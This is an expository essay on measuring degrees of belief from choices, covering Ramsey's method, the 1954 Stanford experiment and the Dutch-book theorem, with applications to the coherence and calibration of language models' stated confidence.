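# Measuring Belief by Bets: Subjective Probability and the Coherence of Language-Model Credences

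## Degrees of belief, bets and a language model's stated confidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring credences by the choices they lead to. He also argued that people whose credences break the laws of probability expose themselves to bets that lose whatever happens. Researchers now apply both ideas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. These models will give a probability for almost any claim when asked.

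A language model's stated confidence can conflict with its betting choices. Suppose a model reports that it is 90% sure that a certain bridge opened before 1900. The user then offers it a ticket that costs 70 cents and pays one dollar if the claim is true, and the model declines. Buying makes sense for anyone who puts the chance above 70%, so the refusal fits badly with the report, and it is unclear which of the two shows the model's confidence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, raise nearly the same puzzle with a model that gives an event a 60% chance and then rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Philosophers dispute whether a model has any confidence to show, but understanding that dispute first requires some vocabulary.

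### Credence, utility and the price of a bet

Choices depend on credence and also on utility, a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The standard account of rational choice combines them. For each available action, multiply the utility of every possible outcome by the credence that it will come about, and add up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility, and a rational agent takes the action with the highest one. In the notation of Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, an agent that has seen evidence $x$ picks the action $a$ that maximises

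$$\sum_{\theta} P_S(\theta \mid x)\, u(a, \theta)$$

where $\theta$ runs over the possible states of the world, $P_S$ is the agent's credence in each state and $u$ is its utility.

A bet, in its simplest form, is a ticket with a price and a prize. The buyer pays the price now and collects the prize if the proposition turns out true. The betting quotient is the price, as a share of the prize, at which an agent would take either side of the bet, buying the ticket or selling it. Take an agent with a credence of 0.7 that values money linearly, meaning that each extra cent adds the same utility however many cents it already has. For a one-dollar prize at a price of $q$ dollars, the buyer gains $1-q$ with probability 0.7 and loses $q$ with probability 0.3, so the expected gain is

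$$0.7(1-q) - 0.3q = 0.7 - q.$$

The seller's expected gain is the negative of the buyer's, $q - 0.7$. The agent wants to buy below 70 cents and sell above it, and at exactly 70 cents it has no reason to prefer either side. So 70 cents is the fair price, and the betting quotient is 0.7, equal to the agent's credence.

Odds are another way to express a credence. Smolin and Wilder's bet gains $r$ points if the event occurs and loses one point otherwise, so it is worth taking for an agent that values points linearly when its credence exceeds $1/(r+1)$. At 2:1 odds the threshold is one third. A model with a real credence of 60% was well above that and should have accepted the bet.

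Decisions that don't look like gambling have the same structure as bets. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who has failed every course so far and may drop out. The loss is 100 for giving unnecessary academic support and 1,000 for failing to step in before a dropout. Support is therefore the better choice whenever the probability of dropout is above 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 0.091. A model that reports a 20% chance of dropout and then withholds support has turned down a favorable bet.

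An experimenter who knows the utilities can work backwards from choices to credences, but a single choice yields only an inequality. If the model with the bridge values money linearly, its refusal shows only that its credence is at most 0.7, and the experimenter would have to lower the price step by step until the model bought. If it doesn't value money linearly, the refusal is even weaker evidence. At a credence of 0.9, the ticket offers a 90% chance of gaining 30 cents and a 10% chance of losing 70. An agent could consistently decline it if a cent lost mattered nearly four times as much as a cent won. Smolin and Wilder found that the weaker models they tested often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet, and they allow that risk aversion could explain this. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

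### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, until these probabilities approximate the patterns in a large body of internet text. To write, the system draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The first draw may return "David", and the next draw may return "Fincher" once "David" has been added.

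The probabilities in this process are about text. A high probability for "David" is an estimate that the word "David" comes next, not a degree of belief that David Fincher directed the film. When a user asks how sure the model is and it answers "75%", the model has sampled that answer at random from the same kind of probabilities, so a second request may return a different figure. For this reason, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues average five separate answers to get the model's stated probability.

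### Four readouts of confidence

Token-probability confidence comes from the model's output probabilities. The researcher enters "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and looks up the probability of the token "True". If it is 0.75, the researcher records 0.75 as the model's confidence in the statement. For multiple-choice questions, the researcher compares the probabilities of the option letters instead. The method requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial systems hide.

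Estimating confidence from agreement among repeated samples needs no such access. The researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts how often it gives each answer. In Keeling and Street's illustration, "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials suggests a confidence of around 95% in that answer. If the model answers Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 and Quentin Tarantino 25, this suggests a confidence of about 40% in Fincher. The method requires many queries for each estimate.

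Verbal confidence is the probability or confidence level that a model states in words or numbers when asked. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, collected it on a scale from 0 to 100 and on a scale of ten labelled classes. In the usual procedure, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes it, a separate query gives the model the question, the answer options and its own earlier answer, and asks how likely that answer is to be correct. Verbal confidence is easy to collect, and Kumaran regards it as the only measure available for many deployed models. It can also be nearly useless. On one multiple-choice benchmark, more than 98% of the numerical ratings from Google's Gemma 4 31B were exactly 100.

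The remaining readout is the model's choices when a researcher offers it bets or lets it abstain, meaning decline to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points and an abstention scores zero. Answering with confidence $c$ has an expected score of $c - (1-c)\lambda$, which is positive only when $c$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure; with a penalty of 10 it needs about 91%, and with a penalty of 100 about 99%. Each decision is a bet on the model's own answer, and the researcher changes the odds by changing the penalty. An agent's revealed confidence is the probability that best explains a set of such choices, given assumptions about what the agent values.

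Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, found no consensus on which of these readouts is best and used several side by side. The choice matters because the readouts give different results on the same questions. Kumaran measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two benchmarks, token-probability confidence scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Verbal confidence scored between 0.53 and 0.65 on the labelled scale and between 0.51 and 0.68 on the numerical one.

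The verbal reports still helped predict the models' behavior. When the same models later decided whether to show their answer to a (fictitious) user or abstain, verbal confidence predicted that decision considerably better than it predicted correctness. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* likewise reports that verbal and token-probability confidence each improve the prediction of abstention when the other is already in the statistical model. To interpret the statement "the model is 80% confident", a reader therefore needs to know how the 80% was obtained.

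### Accuracy, calibration, coherence and agreement with action

Whichever readout a researcher uses, the confidence numbers can be good in four different ways, and people discussing "reliable confidence" often fail to distinguish them.

Accuracy is how close a forecast is to what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. For example, about 70% of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70% are true. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

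A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could yield them all. In an example from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a low reasoning setting, gave a 50% probability that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate chat, a 55% probability that a non-Democrat would. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 105%. A bettor who sold the model a one-dollar ticket on each outcome at the model's own prices would take in $1.05 and pay out $1.00, whoever wins. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee the agent a loss. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, and *Revealed Rationality*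 (2026) takes up this theorem as a way of evaluating language models.

A forecaster's probabilities can easily be coherent and wrong. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) imagine a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. The forecaster assigns probability 1 to that outcome and 0 to every other, which is perfectly coherent. This forecaster will lose money repeatedly, but a bettor who knows only the forecaster's prices cannot construct a set of bets that is guaranteed to win.

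A forecaster can also be well calibrated but incoherent. Suppose a forecaster covers races between three horses and, for each race, states a probability for six claims: that each horse wins and that each horse does not. One horse wins and two do not, so exactly three of the six claims come true in every race. A forecaster who says "50%" to all six is therefore certain to be perfectly calibrated. But the three horses' chances of winning sum to 150%, so a bettor can sell the forecaster a ticket on each horse for 50 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if its horse wins. The bettor collects $1.50 and pays out $1 whichever horse wins. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou find that methods that look well calibrated regularly violate the conditions of coherence in real systems. The models they tested gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time.

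The remaining property is agreement between report and action, which means that the agent makes the choice that follows from its stated probability and the payoffs. The dogmatist who bets every dollar on the 150% rise has this property in full. A language model can lack it even when its reports are modest and sensible. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged about 0.51 on a very hard exam benchmark with penalties of 10 or more for a wrong answer. At that confidence it should nearly always have abstained, yet its decisions followed the threshold rule only 19% of the time. GPT-5-nano is a small model from 2025. Larger models with time to reason can do much better, at least on simple problems. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that GPT-5.5 made no costly errors on their easiest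 tasks with medium reasoning, but often chose poorly without reasoning.

Sun and colleagues also show why a good decision is poor evidence of a good report. They split the loss from a decision into a part due to the stated probability and a part due to departing from the action that probability implies. In the example of the student who may drop out, suppose the true probability is 0.05 but the model reports 0.20. Acting on the report would mean offering support, at an expected cost of 95, while holding off has an expected cost of only 50. If the model holds off anyway, the error in its report contributes a loss of 45 and its departure from the report contributes minus 45. The total loss is zero, so the error can't be detected from the decision alone.

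The four properties also require different evidence. To measure accuracy and calibration, a researcher needs to know the outcomes. To measure agreement with action, the researcher needs to know the agent's choices and something about what it is trying to achieve. Testing coherence requires only the stated probabilities and the logical relations among the claims, so a researcher can do it for events that have not happened yet.

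Two questions follow for language models: whether the probabilities they state are coherent, and whether a model's choices measure its credence when they depart from those probabilities. The second is much harder to answer because a choice reflects utility as well as credence, and an experimenter usually knows neither. Ramsey had the same difficulty with people, and his method starts from this problem.

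## Ramsey's method of measuring belief from choices

Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, proposed a way to separate credence from utility using only a person's choices. He wanted to show that probability theory is a logic of partial belief. But a rule that people should believe something to degree two-thirds is meaningless unless that degree of belief is defined, so he first needed a way to measure belief.

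### Feelings, actions and ordinary bets

Ramsey began by dismissing as plainly false the idea that the degree of a belief is the strength of the feeling of conviction that comes with it. People often have almost no feeling about what they believe most firmly, he argued, because they take it for granted. Even someone who could detect such feelings would lack a suitable scale for them. Ramsey thought the only unit for a sensation was the smallest difference a person can notice, and he saw no reason why a rise in belief from 1/3 to 1/2 should contain as many noticeable differences as the equal rise from 2/3 to 5/6.

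Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, thinks this dismissal was too quick. In 1921, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had published a theory of measurement for sensations such as loudness, which Ramsey doesn't mention. So perhaps a psychologist could measure conviction too. But someone would still have to connect that scale to the odds at which people act. Suppes doesn't dispute what Ramsey says about betting.

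Ramsey held that the degree of a belief is, roughly, the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. This makes it a disposition, like the toxicity of arsenic, which would kill anyone who ate it even if nobody ever does. Someone can therefore believe strongly that the earth is round while hardly ever thinking about it. Ramsey compared measuring belief this way to early research on electricity, when experimenters measured a current by how far it deflected a magnetic needle and could only guess what the current was.

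The traditional way to measure such a disposition is to offer a bet and find the lowest odds the person will accept. Ramsey called this method "fundamentally sound" but inexact, because extra money is worth less to people the more they have, and because some people enjoy the excitement of betting while others dislike it. Offering a bet may also change the person's opinion, a problem that later writers explored further.

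The value of money can distort the measurement. Suppose a woman has $100, the utility of her money is the square root of the amount, and her credence in some claim is exactly 0.5. She will pay at most $43.75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, so an observer who divides the price by the payout to get her credence will record about 0.44. For a ticket worth one dollar she will pay up to 49.94 cents, and the error nearly disappears. Ramsey therefore recommended the smallest possible stakes for bets in money, but he saw that people's reluctance to bother about trifles would then distort the measurement too.

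### The traveller at the crossroads

Ramsey wanted a method of measuring belief that covered other actions besides betting. In his example, a traveller at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is right, though he isn't sure. He then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask for directions. The more confident he is, the shorter the detour he will make to ask, so the longest detour he would accept measures his confidence.

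Let $r$ be the value of arriving at the right place, $w$ the value of arriving at the wrong one, and $f(x)$ the cost of walking $x$ yards to ask. Let $p$ be the traveller's credence that he is on the right road. Ramsey imagines him making the same choice $n$ times and being on the right road in $np$ of them. If he never asks, his total is

$$np\,r + n(1-p)\,w = nw + np(r-w).$$

If he asks every time, he always arrives at the right place but always pays for the detour, which gives

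$$nr - nf(x).$$

Asking is better when the second total is larger than the first, which happens when $f(x) < (r-w)(1-p)$. The right-hand side is what the traveller stands to lose by being wrong, multiplied by his credence that he is wrong. At the distance $d$ where he is only just willing to ask, the two sides are equal, and rearranging gives

$$p = 1 - \frac{f(d)}{r-w}.$$

Suppose the right destination is worth 100 to him, the wrong one is worth 20, and the longest detour he would make reduces the value of his trip by 16. Then his credence is $1 - 16/80 = 0.8$. As a check, carrying on without asking is worth $0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 20 = 84$, and asking is worth $100 - 16 = 84$. A traveller who would accept a reduction of up to 40 has a credence of only 0.5.

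This example involves no wager, but the observer needs to know three utilities. An observer who mistakenly thought the wrong destination was worth 60 would calculate a credence of 0.6 from the same detour. At this stage Ramsey assumed that values were numbers the observer could use. His main contribution was a procedure for getting those numbers from choices too.

### From choices to utilities, and from utilities to credences

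Ramsey's procedure assumes that people choose so as to maximise expected utility. He knew that psychologists had discarded this theory, but he thought it could still be useful, as Newtonian mechanics is, because it comes close to the truth in the cases that mattered to him. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, takes those cases to be deliberate, reflective choices by people who are sober and not under stress, a reading that makes the assumption fairly modest.

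Each option the experimenter offers the person is either a guaranteed outcome or a gamble that gives one outcome if a proposition $p$ is true and another if $p$ is false. In Ramsey's version, the outcomes are whole courses of the world, so they include everything the person might care about.

The experimenter first has to find an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity the person doesn't care about in itself. Otherwise, the proposition could change the value of the prizes. In Elliott's example, the prizes are a puppy and a kitten, and the proposition is that puppies spread disease but kittens do not. A person who is exactly 50% sure of this will clearly prefer to get the puppy if the proposition is false and the kitten if it is true, since a puppy is a much better prize if puppies are healthy. An observer who assumed that the prizes had fixed values would wrongly conclude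 that the person's credence was not 50%.

Next, the experimenter looks for a neutral proposition in which the person has a credence of one half. Take two outcomes, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where the person prefers one to the other. Offer a choice between "$\alpha$ if $p$, $\beta$ if not" and the same gamble with the prizes swapped. If the person is indifferent, then

$$p\,u(\alpha) + (1-p)\,u(\beta) = p\,u(\beta) + (1-p)\,u(\alpha),$$

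which simplifies to $(2p-1)\,(u(\alpha)-u(\beta)) = 0$. The outcomes differ in utility, so $p$ must be one half. The experimenter has now measured one credence without knowing how much the person values either prize.

The experimenter can then use that proposition to measure utilities. If the person is indifferent between "$\alpha$ if $p$, $\delta$ if not" and "$\beta$ if $p$, $\gamma$ if not", the factors of one half cancel, leaving $u(\alpha) + u(\delta) = u(\beta) + u(\gamma)$. So the step in utility from $\beta$ to $\alpha$ equals the step from $\delta$ to $\gamma$. With enough such comparisons, the experimenter can build a scale with equal units. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reconstructs this as a search for midpoints, in which the experimenter assigns numbers to two outcomes, finds a third halfway between them, and repeats this until the scale is fine enough.

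Suppose a woman regards a coin toss as neutral and doesn't mind which side carries which prize. Of five prizes, she likes a weekend away best and a pen least, and the experimenter arbitrarily assigns these utilities of 100 and 0. The experimenter can then work out the utilities of the other three prizes from three comparisons.

| Prize for certain | As good as an even chance of | Utility |
|---|---|---|
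| Dinner out | Weekend away or pen | 50 |
| Theatre ticket | Weekend away or dinner out | 75 |
| Book | Dinner out or pen | 25 |

The experimenter can now measure her credence in any other proposition, such as that a certain bridge opened before 1900. The task is to find three prizes such that the first for certain, with utility $a$, is exactly as good to her as a gamble that gives the second, with utility $b$, if the proposition is true and the third, with utility $c$, if it is false. By the assumed theory of choice, $a = pb + (1-p)c$, and so

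$$p = \frac{a-c}{b-c}.$$

Suppose she is indifferent between getting the theatre ticket for certain and taking a gamble that gives her the weekend if the bridge opened before 1900 and the book if it didn't. Then her credence that the bridge opened before 1900 is $(75-25)/(100-25)$, or two-thirds.

The result doesn't depend on the arbitrary numbers at the ends of the scale. If the experimenter doubles every utility and adds 30, the calculation becomes $(180-80)/(230-80)$, which is still two-thirds. The result should also be the same whichever prizes the experimenter uses, which can be tested. If her credence is two-thirds, she should be indifferent between dinner for certain and a gamble on the bridge between the theatre ticket and the pen, because two-thirds of 75 is 50. Ramsey stated as an assumption that the choice of prizes makes no difference. Where this fails, the person has no definite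 degree of belief for the method to find.

The bridge proposition need not be neutral. Ramsey noted that the outcome with value $b$ must include the truth of $p$, and the outcome with value $c$ must include its falsity. If the woman would be delighted to learn that the bridge is old, the experimenter has to find out how much she values a weekend away combined with that news.

Ramsey's method separates belief from desire by measuring utilities first, using gambles in which the credence is one half. In most gambles, an unknown credence multiplies an unknown utility, so many different pairs of values would explain the same choice. A credence of one half gives both prizes equal weight, so the choice depends only on their utilities. Once the utilities are known, the credence is the only unknown in any further gamble.

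### How the probability laws follow

Ramsey listed eight axioms about preferences that must hold for the procedure to work. The first is that there is an ethically neutral proposition believed to degree one half. Others require that any two such propositions give the same comparisons, that indifference between options is transitive, and that for any two outcomes there is a value exactly halfway between. He claimed that utilities can then be matched with real numbers, but he did not work out the proof. He thought doing so would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result valid only to two. Bradley shows that Otto Hölder's theory of measurement can supply the missing steps.

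Given the utility scale, the laws of probability take only a few lines. Suppose again that $a$ for certain is as good as $b$ if $p$ and $c$ if not. The same gamble gives $c$ if not-$p$ is true and $b$ if it is false, so the credence in not-$p$ is $(a-b)/(c-b)$, which equals $(b-a)/(b-c)$. Add this to the credence in $p$ and the sum is

$$\frac{a-c}{b-c} + \frac{b-a}{b-c} = 1.$$

This result is less of a discovery than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that the definition of credence already assumes it by giving the two prizes weights of $p$ and $1-p$.

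To derive the multiplication law, Ramsey defined the credence in $q$ given $p$ by the odds at which the person would now bet on $q$ if the bet counted only when $p$ was true. He warned that this may differ from the person's credence in $q$ after actually learning $p$. Suppose someone's credence in $p$ is 0.6, their credence in $q$ given $p$ is 0.5, and they are offered a ticket worth 100 if both are true and nothing otherwise. By the definition of conditional credence, this ticket is as good as one worth 50 if $p$ is true and nothing otherwise. By the definition of credence, that second ticket is as good as 30 for certain. The first ticket is therefore also as good as 30 for certain, so the credence in "$p$ and $q$" is 0.3, the product of 0.6 and 0.5.

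The addition law follows in the same way. The credence in "$p$ and not-$q$" is $0.6 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.3$, so the credences in "$p$ and $q$" and "$p$ and not-$q$" add up to 0.6, the credence in $p$. Ramsey concluded that anyone whose credences broke these laws would be violating the rules of consistent preference. Their choices would depend on the wording of the options, and someone could also make a book against them, which is a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens.

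Bradley finds Ramsey's argument weak as a justification for a theory of rational belief, since few people would accept all of Ramsey's axioms as requirements of reason unless they already accepted that rational agents maximise expected utility. The axioms work much better as conditions for measuring belief, because they specify when a person's choices determine a set of credences and utilities. This seems right to me for experimental purposes, since an experimenter can check whether the choices satisfy the axioms before trusting the numbers.

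### Two objections and a change of mind

Ramsey's most criticized axiom is that ethically neutral propositions exist. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel considered the proposition that Dan Quayle has an even number of hairs on his head. Sobel doesn't care whether it is true, but he argues that he would care in any world where he had bet money on it, and that the same goes for any other proposition. Elliott replies that this misreads Ramsey's definition, which compares two worlds that differ only in whether the proposition is true, so the payouts of all bets are the same in both.

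To make sense of two worlds that differ in a single fact, Ramsey borrowed Ludwig Wittgenstein's theory that all facts are built from independent atomic ones. Elliott notes that few philosophers now accept this theory. Bradley does without atomic facts and calls a proposition neutral if adding its truth or its falsity to any other proposition leaves that proposition's value unchanged. He grants that perhaps nothing meets this standard perfectly, but he thinks some propositions come close enough for an idealised theory, such as one about a dust storm on Mars, which makes no difference to his concerns on Earth.

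Elliott would rather do without neutrality. He traces the need for it to the swap that identifies a credence of one half, where the same prize is paired first with the truth of $p$ and then with its falsity. If the prize already settles whether $p$ is true, one of those two gambles is impossible. But the algebra only requires prizes of equal value, so an experimenter could use two versions of each prize that the person values equally, one that includes the truth of $p$ and one that includes its falsity. Elliott proves several representation theorems in Ramsey's style, which show that if preferences meet certain conditions, some assignment of numbers reproduces them. His theorems avoid any problematic appeal to neutral propositions. The method therefore does not require neutral propositions to exist, though they are convenient for the experimenter.

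The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey objected to the gambles that Ramsey's method uses. Suppose the experimenter offers sunshine tomorrow if a coin lands heads and snow if it lands tails. To take the offer seriously, the person must believe that the experimenter controls the weather, and anyone who came to believe that would have changed many other beliefs as well. Ramsey himself wrote of persuading the subject that the experimenter had "the power of the Almighty". He had complained that ordinary bets may alter people's opinions, but his own method looks worse in this respect.

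Bradley answers that the person only has to say which gamble they would prefer if both were reliable. He compares three ways of measuring belief. An experimenter can ask people for their degrees of belief directly, watch what they choose, or ask which of various possibilities they would prefer to be true and calculate their credences from the answers. He recommends the last, which doesn't require anyone to hold false beliefs about the weather. It does require people who can report their own preferences, whereas watching choices, he says, would work as well for earthworms as for philosophers. His answer meets Jeffrey's objection but gives up part of what made choices attractive as evidence, because it still relies on self-reports, though of preferences rather than confidence.

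In 1926 Ramsey treated partial belief as a psychological quantity, but he soon changed his account of what the method measured. In his postscript (Ramsey, 1929), in *Probability and Partial Belief*, he instead treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. The procedure can stay the same, but the two-thirds found for the woman with the bridge becomes the number that has to go with her utilities if her choices are to fit the theory, rather than the strength of a belief that the experimenter detects.

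### The first laboratory test

Nearly thirty years passed before anyone tried the method on people. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, reported an experiment they had completed at Stanford in 1954 and credited the idea to Ramsey. They described it as the first attempt to measure subjective probability from behavior using utilities that the experimenters had also measured. The 1957 book *Decision Making* presented the experiments and revised versions of earlier work on the axioms.

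Davidson and colleagues wanted to improve on an experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, who had let people accept or refuse bets and had assumed that the subjects' credences matched the true odds. That design is very vulnerable to the problem Ramsey raised about people who like or dislike gambling, because subjects can always refuse to bet. In the Stanford experiment, subjects usually chose between two gambles on the same throw, so most of the effect of liking or disliking gambling cancelled out.

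For the neutral event, the experimenters used a six-sided die with nonsense syllables in place of numbers. All nineteen subjects passed the swap test. They were indifferent to swapping the prizes, so their credence in the event was one half. The experimenters then assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and +1 to winning 6 cents, and looked for the sums of money with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5. To find the sum at −3, for instance, they offered a choice between a certain loss of 4 cents and an even chance of winning 6 cents or losing some larger amount. The subject is indifferent when the larger loss has a utility of −3, since 1 and −3 average to −1. In practice, the experimenters found two amounts between which the subject's choice changed, so each measurement was a range.

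Fifteen of the nineteen subjects gave answers that fitted a single utility scale when checked with further gambles. Of the other four, two were reluctant to gamble with their pay, and two were very tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. Among the fifteen, the value of money was rarely linear, even for stakes of a few cents. Davidson and colleagues obtained sixty ranges, and only twenty included the amount that a person who valued every cent equally would have given. Ramsey was therefore right to worry about inferring credences directly from money odds.

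The scales were reasonably stable. The experimenters measured eight subjects again days or weeks later, and two of them a third time. The ranges overlapped in 42 of 48 comparisons. Four of the six exceptions came from one subject, who had some difficulty with English.

To measure a credence other than one half, the experimenters took seven of the fifteen people and gave them a die that could land on only four sides. A typical choice was between a gamble that won 18 cents if the syllable ZEJ came up and lost 4 otherwise, and one that lost 12 cents on ZEJ and won 6 otherwise. For someone who values cents linearly, the two gambles are equally good when the probability of ZEJ is exactly one quarter. The experimenters measured each person's credence with three different sets of prizes to see whether the results agreed.

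For five of the seven people, a single credence could explain their choices across all the sets of prizes. One person's credence lay between 0.23 and 0.27, which includes the true chance of 0.25. The other four had ranges entirely below 0.25, the lowest from 0.17 to 0.18, even though the experimenters had told everyone that the die was as fair as a die can be. For one of the remaining two people, the first set of prizes implied a credence of at least 0.41 and another set implied at most 0.35.

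The experiment used only five people and one die, so it gives very little evidence about how people form credences, and Davidson and colleagues called their probability results more tentative than those on utility. It does show that an experimenter can carry out the whole of Ramsey's procedure, and can see it fail when someone's choices don't fit. The experiment didn't test Ramsey's law that the credences in any two mutually exclusive events add up to the credence that one or the other will occur. Its axioms required credences in an event and its opposite to sum to 1, but didn't include this law. Davidson and colleagues left it out partly because earlier experiments suggested that people's behavior was less likely to satisfy it.

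## The Dutch-book theorem and what it shows about rational belief

Whether people's credences ought to satisfy the addition law is a separate question from whether their behavior does. Later philosophers turned Ramsey's remark about making a book against someone into the best-known argument that rational credences obey the laws of probability. The argument combines a short, undisputed theorem with several premises about bets and beliefs, most of which are disputed.

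### The theorem and its converse

Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, gives three axioms of probability for a finite set of propositions:

- No proposition has a probability below 0.
- A proposition that is true in every possible outcome, such as "it will rain or it won't", has a probability of 1.
- If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities.

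The Dutch-book theorem concerns an agent with a betting quotient for each proposition. If the quotients break any of the axioms, some set of bets at those quotients loses money in every possible outcome. By the converse theorem, if the quotients obey all the axioms, no such set exists.

The proof of the first theorem takes the axioms one at a time. It uses tickets that pay one dollar if a given proposition is true and nothing otherwise. The agent will buy or sell each ticket at her betting quotient for that proposition.

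Suppose a woman's betting quotient for some proposition is −0.05. Selling a $1 ticket on it at minus 5 cents means paying someone 5 cents to take it. She loses 5 cents if the proposition is false and $1.05 if it is true.

Next, suppose her quotient for "it will rain or it won't" is 0.9. She will sell a ticket for 90 cents and have to pay out a dollar on it whether or not it rains. If her quotient is 1.1, she will buy the same ticket for $1.10 and get a dollar back. Either way she loses 10 cents.

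Suppose she is waiting for a parcel and her quotients break the addition law. Her quotient is 0.3 for the parcel arriving on Monday, 0.2 for Tuesday, and 0.6 for "Monday or Tuesday", which the law says should be 0.5. A bettor buys the Monday and Tuesday tickets from her and sells her the "Monday or Tuesday" ticket. Her gains and losses, in cents, are as follows.

| Her trade | Price | Pays if Monday | Pays if Tuesday | Pays if later |
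|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells "Monday" | +30 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sells "Tuesday" | +20 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Buys "Monday or Tuesday" | −60 | +100 | +100 | 0 |
| Total | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payouts cancel on every day, so she never recovers the 10 cents she lost on the prices. If her quotient for "Monday or Tuesday" were 0.4, the bettor would reverse all three trades. She would then pay 50 cents for the separate tickets, receive 40 for the joint one, and lose 10 cents again.

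Exactly one of a proposition and its negation must be true, so the last two axioms together require their quotients to sum to 1. Someone with quotients of 0.6 for $A$ and 0.5 for not-$A$ will pay $1.10 for two tickets that together return $1. The loss grows with the stakes, so she would lose $100 on tickets that pay $1,000 each. Researchers who test language models use such losses, per unit staked, to measure how incoherent a set of probabilities is.

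De Finetti extended the method to conditional probability by using conditional bets like Ramsey's, with the price refunded if the condition fails. Suppose the woman's quotient is 0.5 for the parcel's coming by courier and 0.2 for its coming by courier on Monday. By the multiplication law, her quotient for Monday, given that it comes by courier, should be 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, but suppose it is 0.6. The bettor makes three trades with her:

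- He sells her the conditional ticket for 60 cents.
- He buys a ticket on "courier and Monday" from her for 20 cents.
- He sells her, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays 60 cents if the parcel comes by courier.

If a courier comes on Monday, she gains 40 cents on the conditional ticket, loses 80 on the ticket she sold and gains 30 on the last ticket. If a courier comes on another day, the figures are −60, +20 and +30. If no courier comes, they are 0, +20 and −30, so she loses a total of 10 cents in all three cases.

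The converse has a different kind of proof. If the quotients obey the axioms, they come from a probability distribution $p$ over the possible outcomes. Let the agent bet on propositions $A_1, A_2, \dots$ with stakes $s_1, s_2, \dots$, where a negative stake means selling the ticket. Write $A_i(w)$ for 1 if $A_i$ is true in outcome $w$ and 0 if it is false. The agent's total gain in outcome $w$ is

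$$G(w) = \sum_i s_i\,\bigl(A_i(w) - p(A_i)\bigr).$$

Averaging this over the outcomes, with each weighted by its probability, gives

$$\sum_w p(w)\,G(w) = \sum_i s_i\,\bigl(p(A_i) - p(A_i)\bigr) = 0.$$

If the agent lost in every outcome, this average would be negative. It is zero, so no set of bets at these quotients can lose in every outcome. For the same reason, none can win in every outcome.

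A coherent agent can still accept a bet that might lose and cannot win. Someone with a credence of 1 that the parcel will arrive on Monday would pay a dollar for a ticket that returns at most a dollar. In 1955, Abner Shimony showed that an agent who gives a credence of 1 to anything that isn't logically guaranteed is open to such bets. Hájek doubts that this reveals any inconsistency. The agent can admit that a loss is logically possible and reply that she is completely confident it won't happen.

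### Ramsey's remark and de Finetti's proof

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that Ramsey mentioned only in passing that a book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, could be made against a person with incoherent degrees of belief. Scholars still disagree about what he meant this to show. He also stated the converse, that no such book can be made against a coherent person, though Hájek knows of no record that he proved it. The word "Dutch" came later, and its origin is uncertain. In 1955, the mathematician R. Sherman Lehman wrote that bookmakers used the name "dutch book".

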